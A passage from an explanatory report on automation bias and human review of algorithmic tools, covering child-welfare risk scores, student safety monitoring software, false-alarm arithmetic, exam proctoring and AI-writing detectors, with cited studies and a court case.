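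Many people fall into neither trap. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that wrong advice often reduced performance, but people agreed with it less often than with correct advice and became less confident when they received it. Experts were less susceptible. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI, and on some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. The very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. They did much better than the experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, though this result rests on 30 readings in each condition.

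Besides experience of the task, general training may help people judge a machine's advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, a target to identify, then advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and a chance to change their answer. The cadets used the algorithm's advice more appropriately than members of the public who had done the same exercise. The researchers attribute this partly to the academy's teaching about AI, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to the academy and may have differed from the public to begin with.

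### Screeners who overrode a faulty score

The best evidence that people can catch a machine's errors comes from real work at a child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score the risk in each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the tool marked the investigation as "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop the report.

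The county later discovered that some of the data had been reaching the tool incorrectly, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. Deliberately showing them wrong scores as an experiment would have been unethical. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using records of 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

The workers used the tool but did not always follow it. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but their choices came to match the scores more closely. They investigated 66% of the reports marked as mandatory, and 57% of those marked only because of the fault. They did even better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest.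 When a correct score would have made investigation mandatory, they were about equally likely to investigate however low the displayed score was.

The workers were therefore good at avoiding errors of omission and less good at avoiding those of commission. A drop from 66% to 57% is modest, and the highest band was the only one where the workers showed clear signs of noticing that scores were too high. The comparison also treats the corrected score as the truth, although that score is only a prediction. Some independent support comes from the families whose displayed scores had been too low, who were also much more likely to receive services after the investigation. More than half of those in the 11 to 15 band did, compared with 15% of the other families investigated.

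De-Arteaga and colleagues think this was possible because the workers had heard the call and had the time and access to look up the same records in another system, where the data were correct. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the study does not show whether people hired later would do as well. A school counsellor who knows the student and can open the whole document has some of the same advantages, but a teacher who has only an alert and five minutes between lessons does not.

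### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Overriding a machine can introduce a bias of its own. In one set of experiments, participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. The researchers then varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern known as selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether they believed the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers did not find selective adherence when they repeated the exercise with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a national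 scandal over a discriminatory algorithm.

The evidence from real decisions is mixed too. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They found no comparable pattern by race or neighbourhood poverty in their own study of Allegheny County.

In a school, selective adherence might mean that a deputy head accepts an alert about a boy he already regards as trouble but dismisses an identical alert about a prefect. Each decision would look like professional judgement, so the school could find the pattern only by comparing how staff treated similar alerts about different groups of students.

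### How little anyone knows about teachers

None of these experiments tested teachers on advice about their own students. The closest used educational material, such as predictions about MBA applicants or teachers' performance. It is hard to find experiments that plant errors in AI grades, dropout predictions or behaviour recommendations and count how many of the errors teachers catch, so nobody can say with confidence what share of wrong alerts a teacher would accept.

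Such experiments would not be difficult to run. Researchers could ask teachers to mark a set of essays, attach an AI grade to half of them, with some grades deliberately too high or too low, and measure how far the teachers' marks moved. Marking may be especially open to anchoring, because a grade is a single number and teachers have no instrument to check it against. Behaviour recommendations could influence teachers less, since a teacher has watched the student for months and may trust her own view more. Both predictions are guesses from research on other professions. AI-writing detectors raise further problems, which are covered in a separate section.

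### When overriding helps

Experiments on automation bias count the wrong answers that people accept, but a supervisor also does harm when she rejects a right one. Suppose that a system gives a yes-or-no answer, that a share a of its answers are right, and that its supervisor corrects a share c of the wrong ones but wrongly reverses a share r of the right ones. The final accuracy is

a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × c

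If the system is right 90% of the time, and the supervisor corrects 30% of its errors but wrongly reverses 5% of its correct answers, accuracy falls to 88.5% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3). Out of 1,000 cases, she corrects 30 wrong answers and reverses 45 right ones. She is six times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, so she has some ability to tell them apart. But the system gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, so her mistakes outnumber her corrections.

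The same supervisor would improve a worse system:

| System's accuracy | Errors she corrects per 1,000 cases | Right answers she reverses | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 35 | 75.5% |
| 80% | 60 | 40 | 82.0% |
| 90% | 30 | 45 | 88.5% |
| 98% | 6 | 49 | 93.7% |

The reviewer stops being useful when the system's accuracy passes about 86%. A school could therefore buy better software, keep the same staff and procedures, and find that human review now makes its decisions worse instead of better. With yes-or-no answers, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right, and hers are right 40% of the time.

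Real overrides can be less accurate than that. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI recommendation, and then gave a final answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the recommendation in 395 of these and were then right 96% of the time. In the 104 cases where they rejected it, they were right only 32% of the time. Those images may have been harder, and because there were several possible diagnoses, the AI could also have been wrong when the clinicians were. Overall, the AI helped the clinicians a great deal, leading them to correct 384 errors. But they also changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, and in 33 of those cases the AI had recommended the correct diagnosis.

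Showing people where an error is likely can help them direct their scrutiny. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, used a design similar to that of the trial in Pakistan, with a newer version of ChatGPT and errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. Some of the gain may have come from deferring to the traffic light, which would be a problem whenever the other models were wrong too.

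The arithmetic so far counts every mistake equally, but a school should give some more weight than others. The supervisor of the 90% system corrects 30 mistakes and makes 45, so her review is still worthwhile if each correction matters more than one and a half times as much as each mistake. It easily does if she catches suicidal messages that the software had rated as harmless, and her mistakes are conversations with students who turn out to be fine, but not if she mostly closes genuine alerts. The Allegheny workers' decisions are harder to count, because a high score was only one reason to investigate a family, and a worker could sensibly drop a report without thinking the score was wrong.

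A school can learn little about any of this from how often staff override the software. The supervisor of the system that is 90% accurate overrides 7.5% of its answers, so final accuracy could be anywhere from 82.5%, if every override was a mistake, to 97.5%, if every one was right. To find the actual figure, the school would have to follow up the students concerned, including those whose alerts staff had closed.

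## What happens to safety alerts about students

Suppose a fourteen-year-old types "I can't do this any more" on a school laptop at home at 9.40 p.m. Before anyone speaks to the student, the sentence may pass through a classifier (software that sorts text into categories), a reviewer employed by the software company, an inbox at the school, and a teacher or counsellor. It may also reach the police. The warning can get lost at any of these stages, or arrive without the context that explains it.

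### From the keyboard to the school

Monitoring software can only flag activity while it is running, and not all schools use it outside school hours. Twelve of the 14 companies whose websites O'Daffer and colleagues examined in 2024 advertised round-the-clock monitoring, both in and away from school. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports the latest survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which covered 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12 and which CDT describes as nationally representative. In it, 89% of teachers said their school monitored students' online activity. Of those, 50% said it did so only during school hours and 39% said it also did so outside them.

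Students who know they are monitored can write somewhere else. Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *Why does my boyfriend hit me?*, an investigation for the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, quote a school counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, who found the software good at catching suicide and self-harm until students worked out how to avoid it. A girl in Oklahoma told them she had stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. A lack of alerts therefore may not mean that a student is well, since the student may have switched to a phone.

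The classifier flags words without accounting for why the student wrote them. Ten of the 14 companies say they use AI to flag content, and the other four do not explain how their software selects what to flag. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes the case of Lawrence, Kansas, which uses software from a company called Gaggle. One student said it flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also mistook a photography class's pictures for nudity and deleted them from the students' online storage. Students who had kept their own copies could show that it was wrong.

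One way to recover the context is to ask the student. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a wellness chatbot that does this when its software detects a possible risk. If the student says there is no danger, a clinician reads the conversation within 24 hours to check. Asking is easier when the student has chosen to talk to a chatbot than when software is scanning homework in the background.

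Six of the 14 companies (43%) said on their websites that they employ people to review what the classifier flags. The true number is higher, since O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle among the companies without reviewers, but Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) describes human review. In the 2024–25 school year, Gaggle's software scanned nearly 6.9 billion items, its reviewers looked at more than 8.7 million of them, and the company sent 482,203 incidents to school districts. If each incident came from one item, the reviewers passed on about one in 18 of the items they looked at.

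Reviewers who have never met the student dismiss most of what the software flags. This spares schools many false alarms, but reviewers may overlook some serious messages because these are so rare, as volunteers did with rare targets in the baggage-screening experiment. A school that never sees the dismissed items cannot find out how often this happens.

If the reviewer thinks the sentence might be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, and phones if the danger seems imminent. At 9.40 at night there may be nobody at work to answer. Ten of the 14 companies offer to send alerts to chosen administrators after hours. Gaggle also sells a service in which its own crisis counsellors contact the parents of a student who seems to be in immediate danger, and school staff hear about it the next school day. This reaches the family quickly, but doesn't involve the school counsellor who knows the student.

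Making alerts quick to open can also put students' privacy at risk. Gaggle let school staff open its screenshots without logging in so that they could respond quickly from their phones at night. When reporters made a records request, Vancouver's school district accidentally gave them links to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, which anyone with the links could read. Gaggle has since changed the links to require a login after 72 hours.

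### Who follows up

The chapter on monitoring in *Hand in Hand* gives no figures for who responds to alerts or how schools train them. In the 2022 survey, 65% of teachers were responsible for alerts, but only 31% had received guidance. CDT's *Survey Research on Parent, Student, and Teacher Experiences* (2022) shows that the 31% comes from a question about what teachers' training on student data privacy had covered. CDT's summary describes this guidance as training in how to respond "privately and securely". The figure may therefore omit teachers who learned how to talk to a suicidal student at a separate session, and include some who learned only about passwords and confidentiality.

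Teachers' duties varied with the purpose of the monitoring. Where schools used it to keep students on task, 63% of teachers said they were responsible for following up, compared with 50% for cheating and similar offences and 29% for urgent threats to other people. Staff may receive alerts about suicide and about playing games in class from the same system. Teachers also reported discipline more often than help. At schools with monitoring, 78% said it had flagged students for breaking rules, and 54% said it had led to a referral to a counsellor, therapist or social worker.

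Most teachers called their school's response to alerts effective, both during school hours (77%) and after hours (60%). These are opinions, and teachers seldom learn about the alerts that a colleague or the company mishandled.

### When the police get involved

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account. They had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican, which she is not. When one of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." The school's monitoring software, supplied by Gaggle, flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her mother and a lawsuit by her parents, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, she spent the night in a cell, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest,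 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

The student's mother told Lurye that the comment was wrong and stupid, but that the rest of the conversation showed it was not a threat. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended and should have treated the message as a "teachable moment". But a Tennessee law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Staff under such a law have little time to read the rest of a chat and a strong reason not to rely on it.

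Police also respond to alerts about students who may harm themselves. In the 2022 survey, 37% of teachers whose schools monitored after hours said that after-hours alerts went to an outside public safety body, such as the local police. In Polk County, Florida, officers told public meetings that the school safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and that 72 cases had ended in involuntary hospitalisation under a state law on mental health evaluations. That is about one for every seven alerts. Some of those students may have been in great danger, but a mistaken evaluation can do serious harm. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, told Lurye that many children remember these evaluations as traumatic.

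### Why most alerts about a rare danger are wrong

Even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Take a district with 20,000 students, 20 of whom are at real risk of suicide. All these numbers are invented. The software flags 80% of the students at risk, which is 16, and 1% of the other 19,980, which is about 200. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 16 out of 216, or about 7%. The general formula is

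positive predictive value = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, s is the share of at-risk students the software flags, and f is the share of other students it flags. In this district b is only 0.1%, so f matters much more than s.

| Change to the system | True alerts | False alerts | At-risk students missed | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 200 | 4 | 7% |
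| Software flags every at-risk student | 20 | 200 | 0 | 9% |
| Software makes half as many false alerts | 16 | 100 | 4 | 14% |
| A reviewer dismisses 180 false alerts and 2 true ones | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% |

Adding the reviewer improves the alerts far more than better software does, but it also means that two more students are missed. The school will notice that the alerts have improved, but probably not that more students are being missed.

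The result also depends on what counts as a correct alert. *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*, published in The Pitch, reports that 11.7% of students in a 2024 Missouri survey said they had seriously considered suicide. If software meant to find those students still flagged 80% of them and 1% of everyone else, 91% of its alerts would be correct. No real system is likely to find so many, since most of those students may never type anything about it. But a vendor that counts any sign of distress and a critic who counts only imminent danger could honestly report very different accuracy for the same alerts.

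Lurye found that companies closely guard their rates of false alerts, so the public can learn them only where schools keep track themselves. Research on predicting suicide from clinical information gives little reason for optimism. Scimex (2025) reports a *PLOS Medicine* study which found that machine learning had substantial false positive rates and did no better than older risk assessment tools. Those systems forecast what a patient will do, which is harder than recognising a message in which a student has already described a plan.

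### What the counts from Lawrence show

Lawrence is one of the few places with a public count of these alerts. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. Over 200 of the false alarms came from homework. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. Its officials say the software has also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A group of students has sued over the monitoring.

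So officials judged at least a third of the alerts to be real issues, a much higher rate than the 7% in the invented district. But the officials could have been wrong. They saw the software's warning before they decided, which may have anchored them, and nobody independently checked their decisions. They may have accepted some alerts that were triggered by jokes and dismissed others from students who said they were fine when they were not. The total also covers different kinds of alert, so the rate for suicide alone could be higher or lower, and it leaves out every student the software missed.

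An alert can also identify a student's words correctly and still be wrong about the student. The Tennessee girl did write about killing people, and her school, the police and a court all treated that as an issue. Anyone who counted outcomes would probably record the alert as a success, but it was a false alarm if her mother is right about the conversation.

In the year to October 2024, monitoring software issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, about 10% of the district, and about one in four students at one arts school. It marked over 1,000 documents as possible signs of suicide risk and almost 800 as possible threats of violence. Many alerts were serious, but others concerned an essay about consent or a short story with a mildly violent scene, whose author ended up in the principal's office. School officials told Bryan and Lurye that even false alarms were worth following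 up. That may be sensible, but a district that regards every alert as warranted cannot use its records to find out how often the software is wrong.

### How false alarms change the response

Staff who see many false alarms may respond slowly or not at all, which is often called alert fatigue or the "cry wolf" effect. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, volunteers worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. For about nine in ten volunteers, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true. If a counsellor in the invented district did the same, and chose which alerts to follow up without reading them closely, she would follow up about 16 of the 216, and on average only one of those would concern a student at real risk.

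People do not always respond this way. In a 2009 study, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 warnings from actual air traffic control that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored more warnings, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers had often acted before the warning came. They could see the aircraft on their own screens, so they could judge for themselves which warnings to ignore. A counsellor who knows the student and can open the document is in a similar position if she has time to read it.

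She may not have time, because some systems produce far more alerts than others. The Vancouver counsellor received three or four a month. Gaggle's 482,203 incidents came from about 6 million students, or roughly 80 for every 1,000. Lightspeed Systems' *How Lightspeed Alert Helped Schools Respond to Crisis in 2024* gives figures for a rival product that work out at about 460 alerts for every 1,000 students, though the companies may count differently. New Franklin, a Missouri district of about 400 students, uses a free version of Bark, which has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts there since 2022, or at least 500 per student.

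Nobody can read all of those carefully. The Pitch quotes New Franklin's technology director, who uses what she knows about students to move those who have caused concern before up the priority list. This is a reasonable use of limited time, and it adds some of the context the classifier lacks. But a student whose first alert is also the most serious one starts near the bottom of the list.

A high rate of false alarms can also make a product of little use. A client of Social Sentinel, a service that scanned social media, estimated that 90% of its alerts were false positives, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The client could point to only a couple of situations in the past year that it had not already known about. The chief executive of the company selling the service said it errs on the side of caution when sending alerts.

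### The case for monitoring

Software has found students whom no adult was worried about. Tracy Clements, then director of counselling in Neosho, Missouri, was offered an early version of GoGuardian Beacon, a program that looks for signs of suicide and violence. She replied that she had no time for toys. Within weeks, the program alerted her that a student had searched for how much of a medicine would kill someone. She could not reach the parents, so she drove to the house and saw pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. Clements told The Pitch that the software caught some students before their behaviour changed, including sociable high achievers who hid their distress well, because "kids are more honest with Google".

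A counsellor in Vancouver said that alerts gave her a reason to meet students she had not met before. In a district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking knew that a member of staff was reading the messages and used them to ask for help. In Durham, North Carolina, most staff surveyed during a trial found the software useful. The district still dropped the software in 2023, after hearing that one alert had revealed a student's sexuality or gender identity to an unsupportive family and another had exposed something a student wrote after a teacher promised confidentiality.

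*Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer, 2024) reports that a national shortage of mental health professionals, particularly in schools, has led administrators to turn to monitoring software. Schools still need people to help the students it identifies. Boudreaux, an ethics researcher at RAND, an American research institute, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors.

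### Claims of lives saved

Gaggle says that it helped save 1,088 students' lives in 2024–25 and 6,344 over five years. It told Education Week (2021) that an earlier total of 1,408 counted cases in which a district reported that a life had been saved, the flagged content contained a "clear and definitive" suicide plan, or both. Some of these students probably would have died otherwise. But the method counts every such plan as a death prevented, although many people who plan suicide never attempt it and many who attempt it survive.

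National figures suggest how large the exaggeration could be. Gaggle's count of 1,088 lives saved in a year, among about 6 million students, is 18 per 100,000. The suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 was 11 per 100,000 in 2021, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If most of those lives were saved from suicide, Gaggle's students would otherwise have died by suicide at well above the national rate, even though many are younger than the ages at which suicide is most common.

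The claim for Beacon is weaker still. GoGuardian (2025) announced that the program had "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm" since March 2020. According to a footnote, this is the number of students its alerts flagged as at risk. GoGuardian therefore assumed that every alert was right, that each student would otherwise have come to harm, and that the school's response always worked.

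Neosho's record is more striking. According to GoGuardian's *Beacon's Role in Saving Lives in Neosho Schools*, the district had eight suicides in the four years before it adopted the program, almost 30 times the national average, and none in the four years after. But at the national rate, a district of that size would average about 0.27 suicides in four years and would have none about three-quarters of the time. The four years without a suicide therefore don't show what ended the earlier run of deaths. Clements, who now works for GoGuardian, had already started a community task force on mental health, and she does not give the software full credit.

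In 2023 an independent review by RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks from this kind of monitoring, and no comprehensive study of its effect on suicide prevention. K-12 Dive reports that RAND considered the tools potentially useful, but that the parents, advocates and school staff RAND interviewed worried about accuracy and oversight. In January 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics concluded in *Monitoring Software for Suicide Risk in Schools* that there was not enough data to know how well the tools identify students at risk.

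*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* (2025), published a few months later, compares suicide figures from 2018 to 2022 in 65 counties where schools made sustained use of Beacon with those in 1,236 other counties. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that checks whether the gap between two groups changes after one of them adopts something new. The two groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the counties with Beacon, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for population and region.

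This is better evidence than a count of alerts because it measures deaths and includes a comparison group. But the schools chose whether to use Beacon and whether to keep it. Those that did may also have hired more counsellors or reopened sooner after the pandemic, and either could have affected suicide rates. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. County figures include young people whose schools did not use the program. If it covered half of a county's young people and had no effect on the rest, the rate among those it covered would have had to fall by 53% to produce the reported effect. The study says its causal conclusions are limited. GoGuardian (2025) uses "we" to describe the analysis in a blog post, so the company may have carried it out.

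Automated monitoring may well prevent suicides in other settings. *Reduction in suicides and suicide attempts following implementation of AI-based video surveillance* (2026) reports fewer suicides and suicide attempts in the Stockholm metro after AI video surveillance was introduced. It says such systems could help where staff can respond in time or restrict access to the means of suicide. A person on a platform is in a known place with staff nearby, but a student typing at home at 9.40 at night may be far from anyone who will see the alert.

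### Whether staff still watch for themselves

Monitoring could save some students but put others at risk if staff assumed that a student without an alert was well. The experiments on complacency make this plausible, especially for teachers who are also running a class. RAND found little evidence on the risks of monitoring in 2023, and none of the later work described above measured this one. The counts from Lawrence and Vancouver record only what the software flagged, so they cannot show whether adults became less likely to notice struggling students themselves.

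Some staff seem to keep watching for problems themselves. Social Sentinel's client already knew about nearly all the real problems in its alerts, so people there were evidently still finding them in other ways. Software also doesn't replace a teacher's observation when it catches a student who shows no outward sign of distress, as Clements says it did.

Monitoring software can also reduce the attention students get from adults by using money that could pay for staff. Vancouver's latest three-year contract with Gaggle costs $328,036, which Bryan and Lurye say is about the cost of one extra counsellor. A district that buys software instead of hiring a counsellor has one fewer adult getting to know students, even if the other staff are as attentive as before.

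A district could investigate whether monitoring software makes staff less attentive by installing it in some schools a year before the others and counting the concerns that staff in each group raised without an alert. A lower count in the monitored schools would not prove that staff had become less attentive, because the software might have flagged the same students first. Researchers would also have to find out whether an adult had noticed something beforehand when a student came to harm without any alert. Such cases are rare, so researchers would need records from many districts.

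## How teachers handle software accusations of cheating

When software flags possible cheating, a teacher has to decide whether the student is guilty. If the teacher is wrong, an honest student can lose a grade or even a degree. The main tools are exam proctoring software and AI-writing detectors. Most of the evidence comes from universities, where disputes that students take to a court or an ombudsman leave a public record.

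### From a webcam to a suspicion level

Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, describe how Proctorio, a widely used product, works. It records the student's webcam, microphone and computer activity. It measures things such as head and eye movement, sound, the number of faces in view, copying and pasting, and switching to another window, and the teacher can weight each measure. It also counts abnormalities, which are differences between a student's behaviour and the class average. It then gives the teacher a suspicion level from 0 to 100, where by default up to 35 is low and 60 or above is high, along with the recording, with the suspicious moments marked.

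The suspicion level depends on the teacher's settings and on how the rest of the class behaved. The teacher can change the settings after the exam, so the same recording can produce different levels. Innocent behaviour can also raise the level. The University of Iowa gives instructors a sample letter for students whose high suspicion level came from noise in the room. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*, a 2024 review, warns that false flags are more likely for some demographic groups.

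### Flags that instructors did not review

ProctorU sold live proctoring by trained staff and a cheaper service in which software recorded exams and flagged suspicious moments for instructors to review. It withdrew the cheaper service in May 2021, saying that schools and testing bodies had reviewed only about 11% of the flagged sessions (ProctorU, 2021). It also said the service increased the risk of unfair accusations, since software might flag a student for rubbing their eyes or because a dog barked. Another reason it gave was that the service made too much work for instructors. Reviewing a one-hour exam for a class of 150 could take nine hours, which is under four minutes per student and allows time to check the flagged moments but not to watch the whole exam.

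Under ProctorU's new arrangement, software still flagged possible cheating, but a trained proctor and one other person had to verify the behaviour before the instructor made the final decision, according to Higher Ed Dive. ProctorU had a commercial reason to criticise its cheaper product, because customers who gave it up would need a service with human proctors.

An audit at the University of Iowa, which used Proctorio, produced a similar figure of 14%, but reports disagree about what it measured. ProctorU says that faculty reviewed 14% of flagged sessions, while Inside Higher Ed says that 14% of faculty analysed their results and gives ProctorU's own figure as about 10% of faculty. The two measures could differ because instructors who review any flagged sessions may review all of them or only a few.

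The fullest account is Miller (2020), *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online*, which describes an audit of alerts in online courses in autumn 2019. A central department had offered to review alerts for instructors, but 73% of instructors declined, and only 14% of the alerts in their courses were reviewed. In the other courses, the department reviewed more than 90%. If all the courses produced similar numbers of alerts, about 35% were reviewed across the university. The auditors wanted a way to hold instructors accountable for alerts they did not review. Managers responded by making central review the default.

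### A test with planted cheats

Reviewing every flag would not help much if the software flagged the wrong people. Bergmans and colleagues tested this at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, where 30 computer science students volunteered to sit a mock exam. The researchers asked six to cheat using methods they chose themselves, and five to act nervously but answer honestly. Staff then reviewed the recordings without knowing who had done what. They could see Proctorio's suspicion levels, which determined how much of each recording they were meant to watch.

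Proctorio flagged none of the six cheats and none of the honest students, including the nervous ones. The human reviewers caught one cheat and wrongly suspected one honest student. They found watching whole recordings so boring that they all switched to clicking on the moments the software had marked, which made them less likely to find anything it had missed.

The six cheats were unusually hard to catch because they had technical skills, could plan together and were asked to concentrate on technical methods. The sample was also so small that software able to catch 40% of such students would still miss all six about one time in 20. But for three of the six, the researchers found no settings that would have put the student among the most suspicious fifth of the class. The test dates from 2020 and covered one product, so it is poor evidence about current software.

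Bergmans and colleagues compared proctoring to a placebo because most of the students believed it would deter cheating, even though it detected so little. There is some evidence that it does. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) describes a study of 648 students in two online courses, where average exam scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower with webcam proctoring than in earlier classes without it. The study's researchers attributed the difference to deterred cheating, although the stress of being recorded may explain part of it. Recording exams may therefore deter some cheating even if the instructor never watches the recordings.

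### From an essay to a percentage

Some AI-writing detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model goes through the text and estimates the probability of each word, given the words before it. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i. If the model gave every word a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity is 10. If it gave every word a one-in-fifty chance, the perplexity is 50. AI writing tends to have low perplexity because language models favour likely words. But people who rely on common words and stock phrases also write predictable prose, and many of them are writing in a second language.

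Other detectors learn from samples which features distinguish human writing from AI writing. In either case the teacher usually sees a percentage, which is easy to misread. A Turnitin score of 100% means that the software classified all of the text as AI-written, not that the classification is certain to be correct.

Early detectors made many mistakes. Topaz and Bahl report that in 2023 seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written an average of 61% of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, but almost none of the essays by American eighth graders. Newer detectors seem better. In a 2026 comparison of four detectors on 160 documents of known origin, which Topaz and Bahl also describe, false positives were rare, and one detector did well even on AI text that had been disguised. Only 40 of the documents were entirely human-written, too few to tell a false positive rate of 1% from one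 of 3%. At a university that marks 50,000 honest essays a year, a 1% rate would mean 500 false accusations and a 3% rate would mean 1,500. The researchers advised against using a detector as the sole evidence when the stakes are high.

*Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing, and found that the same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. In tests on 642 published abstracts, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that permitted kinds of editing could trigger flags, while disguising AI text cut the detection rate to below 4%. If the same is true of student essays, a student who openly uses a permitted editing tool could be more likely to be flagged than one who disguises AI text. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply on short answers,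 but still favours training and agreed rules for the whole institution over a ban.

### What teachers do with the score

Detectors are common in American schools. In the 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, Laird and colleagues found that 43% of teachers regularly used one, and 71% said that student use of AI had given them the extra burden of working out whether students had done their own work. More than a third knew of a student at their school who had lost credit for an assignment after the school found they had cheated with AI. About one in seven knew of an accusation that nobody could prove or that turned out to be wrong.

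These surveys do not show how much weight teachers give to a score. In *More Teachers Are Using AI-Detection Tools* (Prothero, 2024), a principal in Maine describes a teacher who noticed that a student's paragraphs about Supreme Court cases were unlike the student's earlier work. She ran them through a detector and used the result as "her decider", and the student then admitted using AI. The teacher already suspected the student before she saw the score, which should have protected her from anchoring on it. But if the detector had cleared the work, she might have dropped a correct suspicion. At the time, only 28% of teachers had received guidance on what to do when they suspected a student of using ChatGPT.

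Other teachers use detectors mainly as a deterrent or to confirm what they already believe. *Mapping Instructors' Attitudes Towards Cheating with AI* (2026), a study of posts on an online forum, quotes an instructor who wrote that "the cheating jumps off the page even without the detector". The study also found that repeatedly dealing with AI-written work left instructors frustrated and less connected to their students.

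### Decisions that students challenged

A New York court considered a disputed score in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026). A history professor at Adelphi University gave a first-year student with autism a zero on an essay after Turnitin returned an AI score of 100%. The student said he had used Grammarly, a writing aid, but that AI had not written the essay. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which put the chance of AI authorship at 0%.

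The professor reported the case to the university's academic integrity officer, expecting the officer's team to examine the evidence and reach its own decision. Instead, the officer wrote to the student that the professor "has found you responsible" and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. When the professor learned of this, he emailed the student, explained what he had expected and encouraged him to object. The same officer rejected the student's appeal, saying a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence good enough.

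In January 2026 the court annulled the decision. The judge found that the professor's email had undermined the accusation and that the student had not been allowed an adviser. She also found that the officer had failed to consider the other detectors' results and should not have handled an appeal against his own decision. She did not rule on whether Turnitin was accurate. The two scores of 0% were no better evidence than the score of 100%, but the disagreement gave the university a reason to look for other evidence. According to Newsday, the university was also suspicious because the essay seemed "too advanced" for a first-year student, but a tutor from a university support programme had helped him with it.

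The *Casework note* from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles student complaints in England and Wales, puts the burden of proof on the university. The university should share any detector report with the student, weigh it against other evidence and give clear reasons for its decision. It can also ask for notes and drafts, compare the essay with earlier work, or hold a viva, an interview to test whether the student understands what they submitted.

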